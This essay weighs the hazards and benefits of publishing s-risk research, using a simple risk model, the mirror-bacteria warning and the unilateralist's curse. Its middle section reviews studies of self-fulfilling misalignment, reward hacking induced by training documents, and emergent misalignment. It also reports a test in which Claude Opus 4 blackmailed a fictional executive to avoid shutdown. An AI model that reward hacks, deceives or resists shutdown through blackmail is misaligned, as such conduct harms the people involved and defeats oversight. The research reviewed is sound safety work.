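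S-risk research gives malicious actors almost no new ideas. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* is fairly typical. It groups scenarios under headings such as totalitarianism and war, and describes each in a sentence or so, for example that AI might help a bad value system gain absolute control over most of humanity. Someone who wanted that kind of control could learn as much from a newspaper. Researchers couldn't provide working instructions, because the technology doesn't exist. The people best placed to develop it would be specialists, who would rely on their own field's technical literature.

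The exception would be technical work on how to make an AI system harmful. In 2016, Federico Pistono and Roman Yampolskiy published a paper on how someone might create a malevolent AI. Computer-security researchers publish attacks as well as defences, and they argued that people working on AI safety needed the same kind of information. The paper is now mainly of historical interest, but this argument for publishing still comes up.

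The comparison works best when somebody can fix the weakness. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program can report it to the company that makes it, and the company can release a fix before many criminals learn to exploit the flaw. An AI developer may be able to do the same for a flaw in its system. But when the weakness is that a cruel government could order its engineers to build something terrible, there is no company to notify, and the government would also read the analysis.

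## Can AI systems learn cruelty from texts about it?

AI developers train their systems on public text, which includes essays about s-risks, so some people also worry that these essays could give AI systems ideas. The forum post *ASI Already Knows About Torture* dismisses this worry, arguing that a superintelligent system would already have read the whole internet. It compares people who fear giving such a system ideas to a snail that fears giving humans ideas about slime.

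The forum post convincingly answers a worry about what AI systems know, but it doesn't address their disposition, meaning how they tend to act when they have the chance. Knowledge and disposition are separate, since a historian of torture may know more about it than most torturers and have no wish to hurt anyone. Buhler raises a worry about disposition when he lists, among the things that could give sadism more influence, the possibility that developers train very powerful AI in ways that make it develop sadistic preferences.

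An AI system's disposition can change without a corresponding change in its knowledge. In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) located patterns in a language model's internal activity that correspond to Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, and amplified them. The model became much more exploitative, aggressive and callous in new scenarios, but its cognitive empathy, the ability to tell what other people feel, stayed intact.

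### How a text predictor gets a character

In pretraining, the first stage of making a language model, developers train it on an enormous amount of text until it is good at predicting how a text continues. *LLMs roleplay characters*, a lay explanation of the process, points out that continuing a text well requires working out who wrote it and why. For example, a half-finished letter from a bitter man needs a bitter ending. The model therefore learns to write as many different characters, which researchers call personas.

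In post-training, developers teach the model to answer as one character, a helpful assistant. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Case for Model Persona Research* describes that assistant as roughly a recombination of personas the model already has. Each persona is a set of traits that tend to occur together in the training text, so strengthening one trait can bring out others that nobody trained for.

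Text about AI could influence a model's behavior more than other text, because a model that has to answer as an AI can draw on it for how AIs behave. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* gives a harmless example. Researchers fine-tuned a model (trained it further) on a small set of texts with lines such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and "Latent AI makes Pangolin". When a prompt told the model that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German. A model might learn to be vindictive in the same way if its training text described AIs as vindictive. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where "misaligned" means behaving in ways that developers and users wouldn't want.

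### Training on descriptions of bad behaviour

In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, a 2025 study at the AI company Anthropic, Hu, Wright and colleagues tested whether training a model on documents about a behaviour makes the model more likely to do it. The behaviour was reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. The team generated two sets of documents that discussed reward hacking without demonstrating it. The first set said that Anthropic's model Claude often does it, and the second said that Claude never does. In the largest model, training on the first set raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.7 to 9.1 percent, and training on the second lowered it to 3.5 percent. One of the other models showed no increase, which the team couldn't explain. Realistic post-training removed nearly all of the most harmful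 effects, but some milder ones remained.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, varied the pretraining text itself. They trained four fairly small models on about 550 billion tokens each (a token is a word or part of one). For two of the models, about 1 percent of the text was added documents about AIs that behave badly or well in high-stakes situations. They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it two groups of questions, each question describing a scenario with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. The added documents covered only the scenarios in the first group.

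| Training text | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered by added documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AI behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AI behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect, even on scenarios they didn't cover. The evidence for harm from bad examples is much weaker. With two options per question, random guessing would give the bad answer half the time, so 51 percent doesn't show a preference for misbehaviour. On the other scenarios, the bad examples made no difference.

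After post-training, the model that had read about badly behaved AIs even did better than the one that had read ordinary text. This isn't completely reassuring, because when Tice and colleagues added the bad examples in other ways, they did cause a lasting increase in misaligned choices. They also trained only one model of each kind, and choosing between two answers is very different from acting.

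A larger experiment mostly did not reproduce these effects. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, a March 2026 blog post, describes training a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents during midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training. One version got the good examples, another got the bad ones, and a third got neither. OpenAI then trained all three to reason using mathematics and coding problems, without any safety training that might have hidden a difference.

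On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three versions ranked in the expected order, but with smaller differences between them. In realistic conversations, the versions with good and bad examples mostly behaved alike, and on tasks where the model acted by itself, the average scores of all three didn't differ significantly. In some tests, the version with bad examples behaved better than the one with good examples. OpenAI's researchers have no firm explanation, but they suggest that reading about misbehaviour might make it easier for a model to learn what to avoid. If so, the effect would resemble the one Buhler hopes for in people, that discussing sadism helps them overcome it. The researchers also say they may have used too few documents.

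Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that later training can easily override a motive learned from documents. Their models assigned ships to trade routes and could either follow a charter of rules or maximise profit. One model first trained on 190 million tokens about the charter. It then trained on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice, and afterwards followed the charter 90 percent of the time when the two conflicted. Replacing only 164 of those examples with ones that favoured profit reduced the figure to 13 percent. The model retained its knowledge of the charter, and its answers in conversation endorsed the charter about as often as before. Motives learned from essays, whether cruel or kind, might be just as easy to override.

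In a 2025 test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a fictional executive who was about to shut it down. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) quotes the company as tracing this mainly to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Anthropic knows its training process better than outsiders do, but there is another possible explanation. A science fiction writer who commented on Transformer's article argued that avoiding shutdown is useful for almost any goal, so a capable system might do it without having read about it. That argument could also explain threats, but not sadism, because causing suffering for its own sake helps with hardly any other goal. If an AI system did turn out to be sadistic, it would be more reasonable to suspect its training.

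### From insecure code to praise for dictators

A model can also become broadly malicious after training on bad conduct in one narrow field. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of computer code with security flaws, as *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts. The model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked about unrelated subjects. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course.

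Other researchers have reproduced the effect many times. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports it in models trained on incorrect answers in many other fields, and in models that had never had safety training. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that when models fine-tuned on medicine, finance and sport were asked questions outside those fields, 27 to 35 percent of their answers were misaligned. But Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the effect as broad but uneven across questions, and could partly predict where it would appear from the model's internal activity before fine-tuning.

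The likely explanation is that fine-tuning brings out an unpleasant character the model already had. The persona subspace study found a pattern of internal activity that was present in one model before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning alone produced misaligned answers 27.7 percent of the time, but the rate was zero when the researchers suppressed the pattern during fine-tuning. Adding the pattern to a model without the harmful fine-tuning raised the rate to as much as 45.4 percent.

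If a model already has a villain persona, it presumably learned it from the vast amount of human writing that contains villains, and a few essays on s-risks would add little. That persona also isn't clearly sadistic. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found that harmful fine-tuning strengthened patterns connected with sarcasm, manipulation and role-play, and weakened those connected with refusals and empathetic language. A model like that may be callous or tend to play the villain without consistently preferring more suffering.

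The security-course result is mildly encouraging for s-risk researchers. The code was equally flawed in both cases, and only its apparent purpose changed. S-risk essays describe harm in order to prevent it, which puts them closer to the security course. But Hu and colleagues found an effect from documents that merely discussed bad behaviour, so an analytical tone may not be enough. Whether a text makes claims about how AI systems behave probably matters more. An essay predicting that AIs will develop hostile preferences is closer to the documents that had an effect than an essay about cruel dictators, which makes no such claims.

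### The missing experiment

None of these experiments tested analytical writing about s-risks or measured a model's preference for more suffering. Hu and colleagues measured reward hacking. Tice and colleagues asked mostly about deception, power-seeking and the like, and their additional personality test covered psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism but not sadism. *Consider keeping your threat models private*, a forum post about Hu and colleagues' results, suggests behaviours related to s-risks as a good subject for a further experiment. A useful version would train copies of one model on s-risk essays, on equally long essays about something else, and on stories about cruel AIs, then compare how readily each copy caused or threatened suffering when it gained nothing else by doing so.

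The best reason to expect a small effect is how little text researchers could add. Most of the change in Hu and colleagues' models came within the first 59 million tokens (roughly 44 million words). Fifty researchers who each published 100,000 words a year would need almost nine years to write that much. Their work would then make up about 0.01 percent of the training text in Tice and colleagues' experiment, where the added documents made up 1 percent. *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, calls anything the group's members write "a drop in the ocean". The group also thinks that post-training shapes a model's values far more than pretraining does, and points out that Claude mostly behaves like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be and not like the Terminator.

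A small body of text can still affect a model's behavior if it describes a particular AI. According to Transformer, Anthropic reported that Claude 4 sometimes adopted the persona of a deceptive AI during training, probably because it had trained on published transcripts from one of the company's experiments. Anthropic had to take extra measures to remove this behavior. But the transcripts showed an AI at work, and s-risk researchers rarely write anything similar.

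Post-training might also fail in situations it didn't cover. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's post suggested that in such situations a model falls back on characters from pretraining. Work by MacDiarmid and colleagues, summarised in *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), gives this some support. They found that standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in conversations but left it misaligned on tasks where it acted by itself. An AI with enough power to cause an s-risk would be in a situation very unlike anything in its training.

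### Keeping texts out and putting better ones in

Developers could filter worrying documents out of the training data. This works fairly well for limiting what models know. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) describes models trained on filtered data that were less able to produce harmful information but did just as well on most other tasks. Filtering may also make models less inclined to misbehave. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, removing most text about AI lowered misaligned choices from 45 to 31 percent. But their filter flagged 9.3 percent of the pretraining data, including neutral text about AI, so the result doesn't show which texts had contributed to the misaligned choices.

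A model can also pick up a disposition from text that a filter wouldn't catch. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes fine-tuning models on stories in which helpful characters had an odd habit, such as talking about bees when someone told them not to do something. The models' assistant characters picked up such habits from human characters they resembled. To keep cruelty out entirely, a developer might have to remove much of history and literature from the training data. Even that might fail if the developer trained on text written by another AI. Qureshi describes an experiment in which a model that preferred owls produced sequences of numbers, and researchers filtered out references associated with owls. A second model trained on those numbers still came to prefer owls.

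Writers can mark a document with a canary string, a unique code that lets developers find the document and exclude it from training data. Adding one takes almost no effort, but it only works if developers cooperate. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* discusses evidence that marked documents got into the training data of Claude Opus 4.5, and says that Google filters out the text of particular tests instead of everything that carries a canary. A canary also doesn't protect against summaries or quotations that omit the code. Hiding a text from automated collection depends less on developers' goodwill. A commenter on the post about private threat models offered to look into letting authors on the EA Forum and LessWrong restrict posts to logged-in users.

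Adding examples of good conduct has produced the best results so far. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, it worked much better than filtering, and the benefit survived post-training. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that documents about the principles Claude should follow and stories about AIs behaving admirably improved Claude's behaviour, even in tests that looked nothing like the training material. OpenAI's results are a reason for caution, though, and Tice and colleagues found that their good examples gave no protection against emergent misalignment. A later correction may work better for that problem, since *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that a small amount of further training on harmless data can reverse it.

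S-risk researchers have begun to study malicious personas in AI systems. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* lists sadism, spitefulness and punitiveness among the traits of concern, because an AI that wanted to cause harm could be much worse than one that was indifferent to people. The agenda doesn't discuss whether the organisation's own essays should be in training data, and neither the Center on Long-Term Risk nor the Center for Reducing Suffering appears to have published a position on this. *Consider keeping your threat models private* claims that s-risk researchers have kept many of their most worrying scenarios private, and so out of training data. It gives no examples, and outsiders can't check the claim.

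## Weighing the hazard against the value of the research

Researchers who keep a scenario private avoid the hazard of publishing it, but they also give up any good that publishing it would have done. The fifth premise of the case against publishing is that the hazard outweighs the good. Nobody can measure either properly, but researchers can still work out what each depends on. Biologists have had to make similar choices about real discoveries.

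### What publishing achieves

Most safeguards against malevolent rulers only work if many people understand the danger. A political party that wants to vet its candidates has to know which traits to look for, and an AI company won't stop one executive from taking sole control of its systems unless somebody there sees this as a risk. A private memo would reach only the organisations its writer thought of.

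Publishing probably does more good when the research is on s-risks that don't require malice. For example, the Center on Long-Term Risk describes a civilisation that exploits future minds to run its computations, simulates evolution in detail, or spreads wildlife through space without considering whether the animals will suffer. The people responsible wouldn't want anyone to suffer, so a warning might be enough to stop some of them. A malicious reader would learn little from the warning, although they could in principle do the same things deliberately to cause suffering.

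Publishing also lets other people find errors. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) describes a case from 2013, when a team reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently couldn't neutralise. The team kept the genetic sequence out of public databases so that nobody could use it to make the toxin, but this also shut out most of the researchers who might have developed a treatment. When other laboratories obtained samples, their results contradicted the original claims about how unusual the toxin was and whether antitoxins worked against it, so the team had withheld the sequence because of a danger that was at least partly mistaken.

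Mistakes about s-risks are harder to catch, because claims about the distant future can't be tested in a laboratory. Nonlinear, a group that helps start projects aimed at improving the long-term future, summarised the literature on information hazards and concluded from one cautionary tale that ideas kept secret from critics are likely to be bad. Corey Wood, who did the research for the summary, countered a similar argument against secrecy by noting that private companies don't share their product development and don't seem to fail because of it. His colleague Florian Dorner suggested that the profit motive keeps them honest. S-risk researchers can't use sales figures to find out that an idea is wrong, so they depend more on critics.

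Open research also attracts new people. Nonlinear's summary lists the loss of potential recruits among the drawbacks of secrecy, because talented people don't go into a field that looks empty or short of money. Fewer than 50 people worked explicitly on s-risks in 2022, so ten recruits would have enlarged the field by more than a fifth.

The forum post that compared worried humans to a snail argues for openness more broadly, on the grounds that a small, closed circle is unlikely to solve any complex risk. Its author wouldn't want to bet the future on the judgment of a few researchers even if they had made great progress, and thinks they haven't so far. The Manhattan Project succeeded as a closed circle, but it was enormous and had a huge budget and a well-defined goal. S-risk researchers have none of these advantages.

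This argument shows that the research should be shared with more people, but not that it should be shared with everybody. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish, writing about biology, point out that telling one key researcher can sometimes bring almost all the benefit of sharing an idea. That requires knowing who the key researcher is. Someone worried about a particular virus can look up the specialists, but nobody knows who will be able to prevent an s-risk in thirty years, and that person may still be at school.

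### A simple model

Suppose that a terrible outcome has a probability *p*, and that publishing some research lowers this by a fraction *r* because it leads to safeguards. Publishing then removes a risk of *p* × *r*. But *M* malicious people also read the research. Each has a chance *u* of getting a motive or idea from it that he would otherwise lack, and anyone who does has a chance *w* of gaining the power to act on it. For small probabilities the added risk is about *M* × *u* × *w*, so publishing makes the outcome less likely if

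*p* × *r* > *M* × *u* × *w*

The model exaggerates the hazard a little, since it assumes that everyone who gains the power uses it and succeeds.

To use invented numbers, if the outcome has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the research cuts this by 1 percent, the research lowers the probability by 1 in a million.

| Malicious readers (*M*) | Chance of a new motive or idea (*u*) | Chance of gaining power (*w*) | Added risk | Compared with the risk removed |
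| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1% | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 million | A tenth as large |
| 10 | 10% | 1 in a million | 1 in a million | Equal |
| 10 | 10% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Ten times as large |

The numbers in the first row favour publishing and those in the last favour silence, although neither set is obviously absurd.

If research could help either to prevent or to cause the same outcome, the amount of suffering at stake doesn't affect whether the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm. More suffering at stake makes the safeguards more valuable and the misuse more harmful in the same proportion. High stakes alone therefore don't show that even a tiny chance of helping a sadist is too much. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, similarly write that a higher potential harm amplifies the security effects of disclosure,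 whether they are positive or negative.

Lewis and colleagues seem to disagree. They discuss a 2001 experiment in which Australian scientists who wanted to control mouse populations made a mouse virus that could kill vaccinated animals. People feared that somebody might do the same with smallpox. Since this could threaten civilisation, they write, reasons for disclosure such as raising the alarm may have to be stronger than usual. That is right if the benefit of disclosure is smaller, such as better pest control, but it doesn't follow if the benefit is a lower chance of the same catastrophe. Some experts thought the mouse paper had that benefit, because it showed that a vaccine alone wouldn't be enough and prompted work on drugs against smallpox.

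When the suffering that research might prevent differs from the suffering it might encourage, the severity of each matters. If an essay helps to prevent one kind of suffering but gives a sadist the idea for something a thousand times worse, an increase in the chance of the worse outcome should count a thousand times as much as an equal reduction in the chance of the other.

The numbers in the table also depend on each other. Suppose the outcome can only come from malicious people who already have the motive and the idea, and that there are 100 of them. If each has a 1 in a million chance of gaining power, *p* is about 1 in 10,000, as in the example. If the chance is instead 1 in 100,000, *p* is about 1 in 1,000, and the same 1 percent cut removes a risk of 1 in 100,000. This equals the added risk in the last row, so the result is a tie.

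*w* can also cancel, which leaves a comparison between the number of people the text newly equips or motivates and the number the resulting safeguards stop. On average, the text adds a tenth of a person in the first row and one person in the last, while the safeguards stop the equivalent of one person in both. This simplification fails if malicious readers of specialist essays are much better placed to gain power than other malicious people, perhaps because some of them work at AI companies.

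Another easy mistake is to credit one essay with the benefits of the whole field. If a thousand publications together remove a risk of 1 in a million, the average one removes 1 in a billion. If that essay also added a risk of 1 in 10 million, it would add a hundred times as much risk as it removed. Most of the thousand would add almost no risk, because they would repeat ideas that readers could already find in earlier publications. But an essay that gives malicious readers a new and usable idea needs a stronger justification than the general usefulness of s-risk research.

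### What anyone can estimate

*M* is the easiest number to guess, because writers can often count their readers and surveys give some idea of how many people are malicious. But the fear about motives concerns everyone who reads the text, not just *M*, because someone who acquires a wish for suffering from it wasn't malicious when he started reading. If an essay has 5,000 readers, one reader in 100,000 acquires such a wish, and *w* is 1 in a million, the added risk is 1 in 20 million. That is half the added risk in the first row of the table.

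The rate at which countries have changed leaders gives a very rough idea of *w*. If about 200 countries each get a new leader every five years, they will have 1,600 leaders in forty years, or one for every five million people alive today. A malevolent person's chance may be higher, because malevolent people may seek power more often than others and because someone could also do harm through a company without leading a country. But most national leaders would be unable to cause an s-risk, which lowers the chance. One in a million is a reasonable guess, but the true figure could easily be a hundred times higher or lower.

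Nobody has measured *u* directly, and the evidence from violent games, news reports and al-Qaeda's memo only suggests that it is probably low for a typical essay. The benefit, *r*, may be even harder to estimate. No s-risk has ever happened, so nobody can count how many the research has prevented. Counting the laws and company policies that cite the research wouldn't show whether they would stop a determined tyrant.

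Lewis and colleagues think that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating it is worse than overestimating it. The model partly supports this view. If someone thinks the first row of the table is probably right but gives the last row a 10 percent chance, the average added risk is about 1.1 in a million. That is slightly more than the research removes, even though publishing is safe if the first row is right.

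But the same reasoning applies to the benefits. If there is also a 10 percent chance that the research cuts the risk by 20 percent instead of 1, the average risk removed rises to 2.9 in a million, which again exceeds the average risk added by publishing. Too much caution in biology often delays a paper, but in s-risk research it could mean that a safeguard against extreme suffering is missing. Overestimating the hazard therefore isn't clearly safer than underestimating it.

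A more radical objection is that nobody can foresee the effects of this research at all, a problem that Center on Long-Term Risk discusses as "cluelessness". Whether an s-risk happens may depend so heavily on things people can't know today that they can't tell which actions make it less likely, and an influence that starts out good might later turn bad. In the model, *r* could then be negative even if no malicious person ever read the research. For example, Buhler worries that fewer sadists could mean a larger future with more room for suffering.

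The Center on Long-Term Risk offers two partial answers. One is to focus on near-term changes that would last for a very long time, such as the goals developers give a powerful AI, so that researchers only have to predict the next few decades. The other is to leave decisions to later generations, who will know more, and to prepare them to make those decisions. Publishing knowledge is one way to prepare them, but it also informs whoever is in power by then.

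Cluelessness isn't an argument for silence either, because silence has unforeseen effects too. However, Gregory Lewis, in a forum comment that Nonlinear quotes, points out that disclosing a secret is much easier than making published information secret again. Waiting therefore keeps both options open, at least until somebody else publishes. But waiting can also have irreversible effects. If developers give a powerful AI goals that nobody can change afterwards, a warning about those goals has to come before they do so.

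### Information that others would find anyway

How much readers gain from a text depends on what they would have learned without it. Convergence Analysis uses this idea in a quick test for people who work on advanced technologies or catastrophic risks. They should first estimate the information's potency, meaning how many people it could affect, how strongly and for how long. If the potency is low, they can publish without worrying. If it is high, they should consider the information's counterfactual rarity, which depends on how many people already know it or are likely to discover it soon anyway.

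When information is potent but not rare, it makes sense to limit what people can do with it. Everyone knows that nuclear weapons are possible, for example, so controlling the materials makes more sense than hiding the fact. If the information is both potent and rare, such as a new way to engineer a virus, the group advises thinking further about the hazard and perhaps restricting the research or its publication. By this test, an essay saying that a cruel dictator might misuse AI is fine to publish, but one that identifies a new way to put pressure on a particular institution needs more thought before publication.

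Nonlinear also summarises eight considerations from a forum post, most of which suggest that rarity is usually low. Discussing what is already public, or publishing a slight variation on it, adds little. If an outsider has an idea about a technical field after a day's thought, specialists have probably had it already. Someone less concerned about safety may soon suggest the same idea, and trying to suppress it may show malicious people that it matters.

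The same post argues that people who want to prevent catastrophes need a full list of the possible ones, while an attacker needs technical knowledge of only one. Publishing the list and withholding the technical details would therefore help defenders more than attackers. This argument applies well to most s-risk research, because a one-sentence scenario doesn't explain how to build the technology involved. It applies less well to extortion, because a person can make a threat without being able to carry it out, so the general idea may be all they need.

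Lewis objects that many malicious people aren't very sophisticated. A typical criminal or terrorist may miss an idea that seems obvious to a researcher but still pick it up from an essay. Nonlinear's summary gives the example of tampering with the painkiller Tylenol, which had long been feasible and then happened in a cluster after it was publicised. To judge how rare an idea is, writers should therefore imagine the reader they are worried about, who may know much less than their colleagues.

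Shevlane and Dafoe partly disagree with Convergence Analysis about rarity. They accept that it matters whether attackers would discover something themselves. But they think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, and disregard whether another group will soon publish the same work or whether a paper adds little to the existing literature. Otherwise, five teams could each publish something dangerous because they expected the other four to publish it soon.

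This is a good answer to the argument that a colleague will publish anyway, at least where the colleague might be persuaded to wait. It seems too strict about existing literature. Scripture and history books would still be available if every s-risk researcher stopped publishing, so a decision by the whole field can only withhold what the field would add.

### Attackers and defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe also explain why publication helps attackers more in some fields and defenders more in others. The effect on each group depends partly on whether they would have had the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. For defenders to benefit, somebody also has to look for a solution, a good one has to exist, and people have to adopt it. In 2003, for example, a researcher published a flaw in the master-key systems that many large buildings use. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole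 system in each building, and locksmiths called him irresponsible.

Knowing how to carry out an attack is sometimes almost no help in defending against it. A centrifuge blueprint would have helped a country build nuclear weapons in the 1960s but wouldn't have helped its neighbour build a better bunker. Detailed instructions for causing extreme suffering would be similar, because safeguards against tyrants don't depend on knowing exactly how a tyrant would hurt people.

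Research on how malevolent people gain power is more evenly balanced, because both those people and the parties that want to keep them out can use it. The parties' task is also slow. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that social weaknesses are harder to fix than software ones, because social weaknesses are often ordinary, useful habits. For example, criminals have used an AI-generated voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and people can't easily stop recognising each other by voice. Trusting a confident leader is a similar habit. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases.

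That conclusion doesn't carry over directly to s-risk research. Their framework mainly concerns deliberate misuse and leaves out the other benefits of publishing, but much of the value of s-risk research may come from preventing accidents. Defenders also have more time. A reform that takes thirty years would come too late to stop a fraud that criminals are already committing, but it could be early enough to stop a dictator whose technology doesn't exist yet.

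Readers gain most from a publication when they can apply the knowledge but could not discover it themselves, which Shevlane and Dafoe call being in a "Goldilocks zone". Almost nobody is in this zone for s-risks at present, because nobody could apply the knowledge on the necessary scale. Lewis and colleagues advise researchers to consider the future hazard as well as the present one, since information becomes more dangerous when the technology it relies on becomes cheap.

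They also recommend considering which kind of malicious actor is likely. If there are only a few, sophisticated actors, researchers can share information that is easy to discover, because those actors probably know it already. If there are many unsophisticated actors, even an easily discovered insight can help them. Anyone able to cause an s-risk would need resources like those of a large state, so they would belong to the first group. Extorters could come from either group, so writing about threats requires more care than writing about tyrants.

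### The warning about mirror bacteria

In December 2024, the journal *Science* published a warning about mirror bacteria from 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates. These are hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that known life uses. Immune systems often can't recognise such molecules, so a mirror bacterium might spread and cause severe infections if it escaped or somebody released it. The scientists thought creating one was at least a decade away, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*.

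Some of the scientists who warned about mirror cells had been working towards making them, as two of them recall in Think Global Health. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, switched from working on mirror cells to opposing them, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) reports. The group didn't rush to publish. David Relman, another member, told an audience at Stanford that they had hoped to find a fatal flaw in their logic, but after several years realised they couldn't disprove the danger (CISAC's *Health Policy Forum*).

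They explained their decision to go public in a 299-page technical report. Creating a mirror bacterium within a decade would take an effort comparable to the Human Genome Project, with many skilled scientists, a large budget and free access to specialised supplies, so reckless or malicious people would struggle to do it alone. Publishing would therefore tell them very little they could use, while making well-meaning scientists and funders much less likely to do the work for them. Mark Davis, an immunologist in the group, told Stanford University (2024) that "by thinking about it now, we can prevent that future completely".

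In the model, *w* was very low and *r* could be high, because the people most likely to create the organism were also the people most likely to read the warning and accept it. Without the warning, they would have kept working towards it. Publishing the full report was riskier than publishing a one-page warning, which would have revealed less. But other biologists couldn't have checked a one-page warning, and they had good reason to want to, because the analysis was uncertain. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* notes that the words "may" and "possible" appear in it hundreds of times.

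The warning has had some effect. More than a hundred scientists met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris to discuss the risk, and members of the group helped to found a nonprofit to study it. In July 2026 the research organisation RAND proposed a strategy for preventing the creation of mirror life anywhere, according to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*. The Straits Times article calls for global rules and for screening orders of synthetic DNA and RNA, while allowing useful mirror molecules. Some scientists doubt that anybody could make a mirror organism soon, according to *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. If they are right, the warning will have prevented less than its authors hoped, but it will also have been less useful to malicious people.

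The same article says that the issue received "a blaze of media attention", so some people who would like to kill everyone have presumably heard of mirror bacteria. A ban could add to their interest. Lewis and colleagues write that when Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan inferred that those powers considered such weapons useful and developed its own. A person who became interested in mirror bacteria in 2024 might do nothing visible for twenty years, so it is too early to say that publishing did no harm. Publishing still looks like the right decision, because the danger came mainly from people who would listen to a warning and could give up the goal without losing much.

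Warnings about malevolent rulers lack both advantages, because the dangerous person won't listen and everyone else has to stop him. The s-risk warning that comes closest to having both is one telling AI developers that a training method might accidentally make a system sadistic. Hardly any developer would want that result, and most could probably choose another method. Publishing a warning may achieve much less when the suffering is a side effect of something profitable, because the people who receive the warning would lose money by acting on it. Factory farming, for example, has continued for decades even though anyone can read about what it does to animals.

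## Who should decide, and ways to publish with less risk

Two careful researchers can disagree about whether to publish a draft because nobody has measured the likely harms and benefits, and they estimate them differently. In s-risk research, no one has the authority to settle such a disagreement. Anyone who thinks the draft is safe can post it on a forum, and the others can do little about it afterwards.

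### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) argue in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that when each researcher decides alone whether to publish, too much gets published even if everyone means well. Suppose several people could each take a step that affects everyone, and each relies on their own estimate of whether it would do good. Some estimates will be too high and others too low. The step happens if even one estimate is high enough, so the most optimistic person in effect decides for the whole group. Bostrom and his co-authors call this the unilateralist's curse.

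Bostrom and colleagues give an example about publishing. In the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works, and each had decided to keep it secret. Staff at the magazine *The Progressive* pieced the mechanism together and published it. They believed that secrecy was fuelling the Cold War by shielding nuclear policy from public scrutiny, and that the benefit of weakening it outweighed the risk of helping other countries build the bomb. Bostrom and colleagues think it is perhaps too soon to say whether the staff were wrong. They are more certain that Thomas Austin was wrong to release a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859 for hunting.

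The size of the effect is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose that publishing a text would in fact be harmful, and that each of *N* researchers independently has a probability *p* of wrongly thinking it beneficial. The probability that at least one of them publishes it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

If *p* is 10 percent, this comes to 41 percent with five researchers and 88 percent with twenty. None of them is careless, since each would judge correctly nine times out of ten. Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse. The winner is whoever valued the item most highly, and so may have paid too much (Armstrong, 2016, *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*).

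These percentages are probably too high for s-risk research, because its researchers read the same essays and talk to each other, and so will often make the same mistakes. If they always did, the probability would stay at 10 percent however many researchers there were.

*N* should also count only people who have had the idea, and there may be just one. But it is hard to know whether an idea is original. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first he vowed to tell no one. He assumed that other scientists were doing similar experiments, and he was right. Bostrom and colleagues find it plausible that some of them had also decided to keep quiet. So if nobody has published an idea that seems obvious, several people may have already judged it too dangerous to publish.

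### Deferring to others without giving everyone a veto

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this situation should become less likely to act alone, by just enough to cancel the group's bias.

The simplest way is to compare evidence and reasoning before anybody acts. This often fails to produce agreement, and with an information hazard it can be self-defeating, because telling colleagues about the idea already discloses it.

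A researcher can also discount her own estimate of the benefit of publishing without talking to anyone. A bidder who understands the winner's curse bids less than she thinks the item is worth. Similarly, the researcher can ask how good publishing would be if she is the most optimistic of all the people who could do it. Bostrom and colleagues work this out for a model in which the true value and each person's error both vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A person who alone can act should do so whenever her estimate is above 0. With two people able to act, the threshold rises to 0.54, and with four it rises to 1, about the size of a typical error. Few people could do this calculation for a real essay, as Bostrom and colleagues more or less admit, but researchers can still demand a wider margin when more people could publish.

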